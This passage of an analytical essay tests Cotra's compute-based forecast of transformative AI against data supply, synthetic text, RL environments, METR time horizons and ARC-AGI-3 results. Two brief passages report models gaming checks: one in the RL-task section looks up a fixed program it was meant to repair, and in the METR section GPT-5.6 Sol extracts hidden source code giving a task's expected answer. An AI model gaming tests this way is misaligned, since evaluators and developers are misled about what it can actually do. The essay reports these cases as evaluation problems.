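With Cotra's values for F and the number of data points, Davidson's 10^36 FLOP implies that an average data point lasts 1.8 days, and GATE's figure implies 5.6 days. If the average were a minute instead, the total would be thousands of times lower.

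In GATE, the requirement affects the whole course of automation. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this share begins to rise when effective compute comes within about six orders of magnitude of the requirement. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 15% of tasks. The starting point also depends on the requirement, so if the requirement is two orders of magnitude too high, automation begins about one order of magnitude of effective compute too late and finishes two too late.

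GATE's figure may be too high for its purpose, because Cotra estimated compute at the efficiency of 2020's algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025's. GATE's explanation of the figure mentions no adjustment for this. At 0.4 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year, a rate that GATE cites, the five years in between amount to about two orders of magnitude. But GATE applies the figure to AI that can do every task in the economy, which is more demanding than Cotra's transformative model and could need more compute.

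GATE also uses the lifetime anchor as one clue to how far algorithms could improve. The computation one brain does in a lifetime is twelve orders of magnitude below Davidson's requirement for AGI. If the AGI runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, one of those orders comes from doing more computation per second than a brain, and the other eleven come from needing more experience. The comparison therefore suggests that nearly all the room for improvement is in learning from less data. Epoch AI relied on this comparison only to a limited extent. GATE's default limit on further algorithmic progress is four orders of magnitude, and the highest value it allows is eight.

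Epoch AI lists the availability and quality of data among the things GATE leaves out, and Cotra's model leaves them out too.

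## Checking whether that much data could be had

Text is the easiest kind of data to check because forecasters can count both the requirement and the supply in tokens. A brain-sized model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens according to the Chinchilla ratio, or 6.5 × 10^14 according to Cotra's curve.

### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of the supply. They first expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2026, but they revised the forecast in 2024, as PBS reported. The revised estimate has four steps:

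1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, though the number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. With the uncertainty in each number included, this gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. Much of this text is of poor quality. Experiments with filters suggest that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
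4. Developers can train on the same text more than once. An earlier study had found that repetition could at most make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes over the text than developers normally make.

Epoch AI puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Assuming a middle value for quality, only about 100 trillion of those tokens are unique text, and the rest are repeats. Studies published in 2026 still cite this work.

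The researchers then projected demand by averaging two trends. The first was the growth of the largest training sets, which held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The second was slower and based on how much compute developers will be able to afford. They found that a single training run would probably use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It would happen about a year earlier if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends to make it cheaper to run.

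The training sets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2026, DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger one. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, up from 23 trillion for its predecessor, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. Going from 15 to 33 trillion in two years means growing about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, disclosed training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in five or six years, compared with two and a half at the older rate. Some developers keep the size of their training sets secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so the largest may be bigger than any of these.

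### How large the gap is

The Chinchilla requirement for a brain-sized model is 20 times the estimated stock of public text, and between 6 and 60 times across Epoch AI's interval for that stock. Cotra's curve implies a requirement of only about twice the estimated stock, which is well within the interval. Whether public text falls far short therefore depends on the data exponent, α.

One can also calculate how large a model the stock supports. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 1.5 × 10^13 parameters. That is a twentieth of Cotra's central estimate but within her range, which starts at 10^13.

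A twentyfold shortage of tokens would also raise loss only slightly. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a brain-sized model would reach a loss of 1.832 on 300 trillion tokens and 1.825 on 6,000 trillion, a difference of about 0.4%. That difference may or may not matter for the model's abilities.

The Chinchilla law may understate the effect, because it treats the effects of limited data and limited model size as independent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of several sizes on 100 million to 400 million tokens and found that reducing the amount of text harmed larger models more. A brain-sized model would be far larger than their largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters, so it could lose considerably more than 0.4%.

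### Repeating the text

The oldest remedy is to pass over the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to cover this. They found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that adding computer code to the training data could stretch it by a further factor of two. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

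Equivalent tokens = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) ÷ R))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses value. As the number of passes grows, the last term approaches 1 and the total approaches U × (1 + R). *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that this is the most a developer can get from the text, however many times the model is trained on it.

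Real training runs can do worse than the formula predicts. After too many passes over its training text, a model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. The formula cannot represent this, and Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, making up to 16 passes over the text. They compared each run with a single pass over the same text, and with a run that used the same compute on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to half that of fresh ones after a number of passes that depended on the training budget:

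Passes at half value ≈ 2.7 × (tokens processed per parameter)^0.24

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to about 5.5 passes. Training on 6 × 10^15 tokens with only 100 trillion distinct ones would take 60 passes.

Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of a fixed amount of text. With 500 million tokens, the lowest loss came from a model with 164 million parameters and about 5.3 passes. Their formula predicts that compute beyond this makes the model worse, whether the developer uses it for a larger model or more passes.

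### Spending more compute on each token

That limit depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. They also found that, with standard methods, loss eventually rose as they increased the number of passes or the size of the model. They fixed this by raising weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorising, to as much as about 30 times the usual setting. Loss then kept falling as the models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size the Chinchilla ratio recommends for that much text.

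Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as an ensemble, helped further. Each model seems to learn somewhat different things from the same text. The table gives the lowest loss the researchers estimated for each method, and the last column shows how many times more text the standard method would need to match it.

| Method | Lowest estimated loss on 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in text |
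|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best number of passes and model size | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size, unlimited ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as if it had been trained on 3.75 times as much text. The gains were similar with training sets of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers kept 83% of the improvement by training a single small model on text generated by eight others.

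Later work has claimed larger gains. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler method with a smaller gain. They hid random words in the input during part of the training, which made memorising harder and helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

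These experiments use as little as a millionth of the text developers have available. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist because the fitted curves for their methods fall at nearly the same rate, but they call that analysis preliminary.

### Training on text written by models

Models can also produce very large amounts of training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. They doubt that paying people to write on this scale would be economical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

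According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), developers make synthetic text in two main ways. They can ask a model to write new documents, as Microsoft did for its Phi models, or have it rewrite existing web pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared the two in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When the training sets were large, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten pages on their own were no better than web text, and newly written textbooks on their own were notably worse. The advantage of synthetic text also seemed smaller for larger models.

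The best share of rewritten text was about 30%. If that held for a brain-sized model, synthetic text would increase the number of tokens by less than half. Filling a twentyfold gap would require 95% of the training text to be synthetic.

Adding a lot of synthetic text helps less than its volume suggests. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. This produced about 18 synthetic tokens for every real one, but helped only as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the benefit had nearly stopped growing. When the model instead inserted explanations into the original documents to show how each part led to the next, the figure rose to 1.80. Llama 3.1, the model that wrote the synthetic text, had been trained on far more text than the experiment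 allowed, so some of the gain may come from Llama's earlier training, though the researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of it.

Their gains come on top of those from ensembles. If the two multiplied fully, the combined gain would be 1.80 times 5.17, or about 9.3, and 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 2.8 × 10^15. Even with unlimited compute, that is less than half of what the Chinchilla ratio requires.

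Repeated use of synthetic text also risks model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a decline in quality when developers train each generation of models on more and more output from earlier ones. For example, suppose a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws a sample from the curve, fits a new curve to the sample, and keeps repeating the process. Samples tend to miss rare values, so the curve narrows until it shrinks to a single point. Language models would lose rare facts and unusual styles first.

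In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse did not occur when developers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found collapse even when real and synthetic data were mixed, and an argument that keeping old data only delays collapse, so each generation may need fresh real data. Kang and colleagues saw no damage from rewritten pages, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks followed the pattern that theories of collapse predict. They tested a single generation, which is enough to judge one training run but not to show what happens over many generations.

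### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and the video to about 1,350 trillion. Adding all 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered indexed text brings the total to about a third of the Chinchilla requirement. The conversion into tokens is rough because a developer can represent a video frame with many tokens or few. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or business from video. Scientific instruments produce far more data, such as DNA sequences, but it is even less clear whether this would help.

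Private messages and posts on closed platforms would add perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but demand has been growing so quickly that the stock would last only about a year and a half longer. Using them would also seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

### Practice tasks for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, developers have to build or buy environments and tasks. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the startups that supply them. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which a program then compares with a correct table. One environment can support hundreds of tasks.

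Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and that more than 35 companies now sell environments. A good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

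A developer that spent $1 billion on tasks alone would get 500,000 to 5 million of them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times per training run and that the developer uses the task in five runs, for a total of 320 attempts. At half a million tokens per attempt, the compute for one task costs about $2,400. The developer could then run 160 million to 1.6 billion attempts, and the compute would cost a further $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that expensive tasks are worth buying.

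On Cotra's curve, the model would need 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If only one in a million has to be an attempt at a long task, it needs 650 million attempts, and $1 billion could be enough. If 1% have to be long-task attempts, it needs 6.5 trillion attempts at about 20 billion tasks, which would cost $4 trillion to $40 trillion. So the number of tasks needed depends mostly on the mix of short and long data points.

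Automation could make tasks much cheaper. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites AutoEnv, a system that uses language models to write environments for about $4 each. But Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew. A model may find a way to score well without doing the work, for example by looking up the corrected version of a program it is supposed to fix. Suppliers have to revise a task many times to prevent this.

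Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If all attempts fail or all succeed, the algorithm has nothing to compare. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks as their models improve.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that better environments are already part of the recent trend in AI progress. If so, a forecaster who extends that trend implicitly assumes that the supply of environments will keep improving, and should not add a separate boost for it.

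### What a shortage does to the forecast

A shortage of data can limit how much compute is useful. Suppose developers could train only on public text and no run above 5 × 10^28 FLOP was worth paying for. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, a developer could afford that run in about 2030. From then on, only better algorithms would raise effective compute, so it would double every 2.5 years instead of growing eightfold in that time. It would reach the short-horizon median in about 2039 rather than 2033, and the medium-horizon median in about 2068 rather than 2042.

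This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without any more data, and that a model trained on long tasks would face the same cap as one trained on text. Villalobos and colleagues do not expect such a hard stop, because they think synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training will probably let developers continue.

If developers can substitute compute for data, the shortage raises the compute requirement instead. The largest single model that Kim and colleagues trained in 2025 was 140 times the size recommended under the Chinchilla ratio for 200 million tokens, and it was trained on eight passes over the text. Its training therefore took about 1,100 times as much compute as training at that ratio would, and it did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text. Adding three orders of magnitude to the compute requirement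 would delay transformative AI by about eight and a half years if effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

Cotra's forecast already assumes a very large model, so the effect on it is less obvious. A brain-sized model trained on 100 trillion different tokens would have three parameters per token, and the largest model in the experiment had seven per token. Eight passes over those tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with 10^31 FLOP for the full Chinchilla amount of data. The developer would save compute but get a worse model, and the formula can't be used to tell whether it would still be good enough.

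The shortage can also disappear where a computer can generate examples and check them. When a program plays a board game against itself, every game produces new data, and the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Computers can also check formal proofs and, to some extent, software that has good tests.

In these cases, generating the data adds to the compute requirement. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a model writes its own training data and the developer uses all of it, total compute is a third higher than for training alone. If only one attempt in 50 succeeds and the developer trains only on the successes, the model has to write 50 tokens for each one it learns from. That takes 100 FLOP per parameter, which makes the total nearly 18 times the compute for training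 alone.

| Kind of task | Where the data comes from | Likely effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and writing | Public text | A soft cap, which developers can raise by spending much more compute |
| Board games, formal proofs, well-tested software | The model's own attempts, checked automatically | Little, apart from the cost of making the data |
| Office work on a computer | Purchased environments and tasks | Higher costs, and a cap if good tasks become scarce |
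| Projects that last months or years | The projects themselves | A cap that extra compute does little to raise |

### Why long projects are the hardest to supply

Under Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis, training would require 6.5 × 10^14 data points that each last about a year. If each of the world's 8 billion people completed and recorded one year-long project every year, collecting that many would take about 80,000 years. If only one data point in a million had to last a year, 650 million projects would be enough, or about one for every 12 people alive.

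Companies have records of many past projects, but these are private and scattered, like the messages on closed platforms. The records also leave out much of what people said and considered. A record of a product launch shows only what happened at the price the managers chose, so a model that would have chosen a different price cannot learn from it what would have happened.

Letting the model run its own projects would solve this, but faster computers would not shorten them much. A model that can do a year's thinking in hours still has to wait a year to find out whether customers renew their contracts. The developer can run many projects at once, but each one needs real customers, money and permission to operate, and an untrained model would make expensive mistakes.

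A simulation would avoid the wait. Developers can build a useful copy of a spreadsheet program because they can check exactly how the original behaves. But a simulated market would have to predict how customers, competitors and regulators react over several years to decisions nobody has tried. Developers would have to check its accuracy against many real projects, and data from such projects is scarce.

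## Testing the estimate against models trained since 2020

Nobody has trained a transformative model yet, so there is no result to compare with Cotra's central figures. But her formula also makes predictions about lesser abilities, and developers have since trained models with some of those abilities.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra's worked example was a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She estimated that training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming one-hour data points and 3 billion parameters. She used the example to explain why meta-learning had achieved little by 2020. She suspected that the models were too small and their data points too short.

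The closest thing to her test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games first, each attempting about nine in a 90-minute session. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it takes.

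In the April 2026 revision of the paper that introduced the benchmark, ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged about half the baseline number per level.

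Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers pointed to Astra's dependence on the Provider Adapter, which rival developers cannot use. The Standard score is the right one for comparing developers. For Cotra's question, the higher score is arguably fairer, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves. The gap between the scores also shows that memory can greatly affect how well a trained model learns, but her formula covers only training compute.

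Astra learned as it played without changing its parameters, by recording in its own compact algebra where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

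OpenAI has not published the compute used to train Astra, and the $19,000 to $26,000 that ARC Prize gives for the two scores is the cost of running the test, so only a rough comparison is possible. Cotra's formula gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a game that takes ten minutes instead of an hour. The largest published estimate for any training run in September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times as much, yet the best model was still scoring 0.5% the following spring. Her figure therefore looks too low for a general-purpose model, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. It may still be right for the model she had in mind, which would train only on learning new games.

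Astra's result is only a partial pass. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and Cotra was thinking of games that take hours to learn. The scores also don't show how long Astra's data points were or how much it had practised on similar games, so we can't tell from them whether learning to learn requires long data points.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that sounds like Cotra's effective horizon length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve to the results:

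Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's figure measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while H measures how far apart the learning signals were during training. In pretraining, the model gets a signal with every token, no matter how long the tasks it can eventually do. A developer could also train a model on attempts that last for days and end up with one that fails at ten-minute tasks, because it had too few attempts to learn from.

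The hours in METR's figure also measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

The paper that introduced the measure gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20. In a METR note (2026), the author admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

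The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. A later METR analysis shows how much this figure depends on choices that seem equally reasonable.

| How METR calculates it | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
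| Using only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only tasks that are not public, and correcting the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because a model that never failed a short task would be better than the real one, yet its curve would fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The correction for errors matters because the human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR's correction is also very uncertain.

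None of the about 230 tasks in the set is longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is also a problem. METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

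In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

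### A check with a trillion parameters

METR's figures can be used to test the simple idea that a model can learn to do 12-hour tasks only from data points that last 12 hours. The test needs several assumptions, because developers of the leading models rarely publish the models' size or training compute.

- The model has 10^12 parameters. This is a round number and not an estimate for any particular model.
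- It reads 4 tokens per subjective second at 2 FLOP per parameter, so F is 8 × 10^12.
- Its need for data follows Cotra's curve, which gives 6.8 × 10^12 data points.
- Its developer had about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to spend, the largest published estimate in September 2025. This may not be what Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

The table gives the total from Cotra's formula, with other model sizes for comparison.

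| Parameters | Training FLOP if H is 1 second | Training FLOP if H is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 10^11 | 9 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 10^12 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^32 |

A trillion-parameter model needs about a tenth of the assumed compute if each data point lasts one second, but nearly 5,000 times the assumed compute, and about nine billion years of experience, if each lasts 12 hours. The largest model that could have trained on 12-hour data points with the assumed compute has about 10 billion parameters. GPT-3 was 17 times that size in 2020.

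The result would change only if the assumptions were badly wrong. Suppose that Anthropic used ten times as much compute as the largest published estimate, that the model is a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, and that the relevant length is the roughly 70 minutes at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time, rather than 12 hours. Each change would narrow the gap between required and available compute by about a factor of ten. With all three, the hypothesis being tested would still require four or five times more compute than Anthropic had.

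So Opus 4.6 probably learned to do long tasks largely from much shorter data points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits this explanation, since it attributes longer time horizons mainly to models making fewer errors, recovering from mistakes, and getting better at reasoning and using tools. A model can practise these skills over short stretches of work. Learning long tasks this way is also evidence against treating the length of a job as the default value of H, as Cotra did when she started from the length of an animal generation.

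Practice on long tasks may still have contributed. The budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP allows data points to average about 9 seconds. If most lasted one second, about one in 5,000 could have lasted 12 hours, or over a billion 12-hour attempts. The check is therefore evidence against the view that most of the data must be long, but it doesn't measure how much a smaller share of long data points helped.

### Reliability and real work

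A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, because an agent that fails half of its day-long tasks still needs someone to check its work. The two time horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. If the fitted curve held at the extremes, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. That is probably too pessimistic, since a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure 99% reliability accurately.

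METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than an expert's. The models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's figures on how its coding agents perform in its own research. The agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. These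 environments are the kind of data that long tasks need most. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

If the agents complete less than half of 2-to-4-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on this work is probably under 4 hours, well below METR's 12 hours for an older model. Ramez Naam emphasizes this kind of difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts that extend METR's trend. He says OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

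Naam's argument is about how soon models will be able to do a researcher's job. It does little to support the 12-hour idea, since even 3-hour data points would require over a thousand times the assumed compute. But it limits what we can conclude from the check, because the work that would transform an economy is probably more like OpenAI's research than METR's tests.

### How forecasters changed their dates

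In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She has since joined METR, and in November 2026 she commented on its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a remark quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy, but the remark did not include a new date for transformative AI.

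METR's study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

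Cotra's original model has no such feedback. It assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate of about 30% a year, and Alexander's 2026 review attributes most of her error to that rate.

Astral Codex Ten quotes her explanation of how she chose that rate. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to 2 to 3.5 years because researchers could work directly on improving an image classifier's score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

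Over five years, her rate makes algorithms a little under 4 times as efficient, compared with about 13 times at the rate in her source and about 240 times at Alexander's figure of 200% a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment to that source's rate accounts for nearly a third of the error, and the rest comes from relying on AlexNet.

Training compute grew more slowly than Cotra expected, at least in published estimates. With the inputs from her 2022 update, the largest training run in 2025 would have used 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times the largest published estimate as of that September, 5 × 10^26. Better algorithms more than made up for the difference. At Alexander's rate of algorithmic progress, 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 in 2020, while her inputs implied the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^28. Developers in 2025 were therefore about eight times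 ahead of her forecast, or two and a half years ahead at the growth rate she expected.

That is much less than the twenty-year error Alexander says she made. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing her date with what forecasters expect now. Most of the difference comes from growth they expect after 2025, and it could shrink again if growth slows.

The same calculation gives an early test of her anchors. Developers have passed 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, the median for the lifetime hypothesis, without producing a transformative model. They still needed about 80 times as much to reach her short-horizon median of 10^31, which they will do in about 2027 if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year. Passing one median without a transformative model would not refute the forecast, because her estimate of the compute needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told Filan.

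Alexander thinks Cotra's broader assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable has mostly proved correct. The main surprise since 2020 was a jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before they answer. Cotra's formula counts only training compute, so it could not have predicted this jump. Alexander doubts that the jump contributed much to the error in her date.

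### Whether models can learn on the job

Cotra's main argument for long data points was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Many sceptics still think current AI lacks this ability. A new employee gets better at a job over months and remembers what went wrong last time. A language model normally keeps the same parameters after training, so whatever it learns on one task is lost unless it fits into its notes or the text it can see. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

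Researchers agree that training a model takes far more data than a person takes in during childhood, but they disagree about how well the model can learn after this initial training.

Before it released ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize predicted that models might solve the games but would still need much more exploration than people do. Astra's results contradicted this, and ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which the best models play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

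The critics reasonably reply that an unfamiliar ten-minute puzzle is nothing like a job, because its rules stay the same, the player soon finds out whether a move worked, and nothing has to be remembered the following week. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI's researchers say that most of the key ideas behind Astra came from people, and that they are still better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one of them was not at all sure that this would last.

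AI could also transform research without learning as people do. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of the team's computing power. People value a tool that much only if it already does a lot of their work, although a survey of staff at the company that makes the agents is weak evidence about the wider economy.

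The data estimate depends on whether a developer can get continual learning from short data points. Better note-taking might be enough, as it was for Astra's games. Regularly retraining the model on records of its own work might also be enough, though each round would use compute and the model could lose some older skills. If either method works, H could stay small.

If a model has to practise learning a whole job, a single data point might be three months of full-time work, or about 1.9 million seconds. A trillion-parameter model trained only on such data points would need 10^32 FLOP. If only one data point in a million had to be that long and the rest lasted a second, the model would need about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the largest published run of 2025. The developer would then have plenty of compute, but would still have to find or simulate nearly seven million three-month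 examples of someone learning a job.
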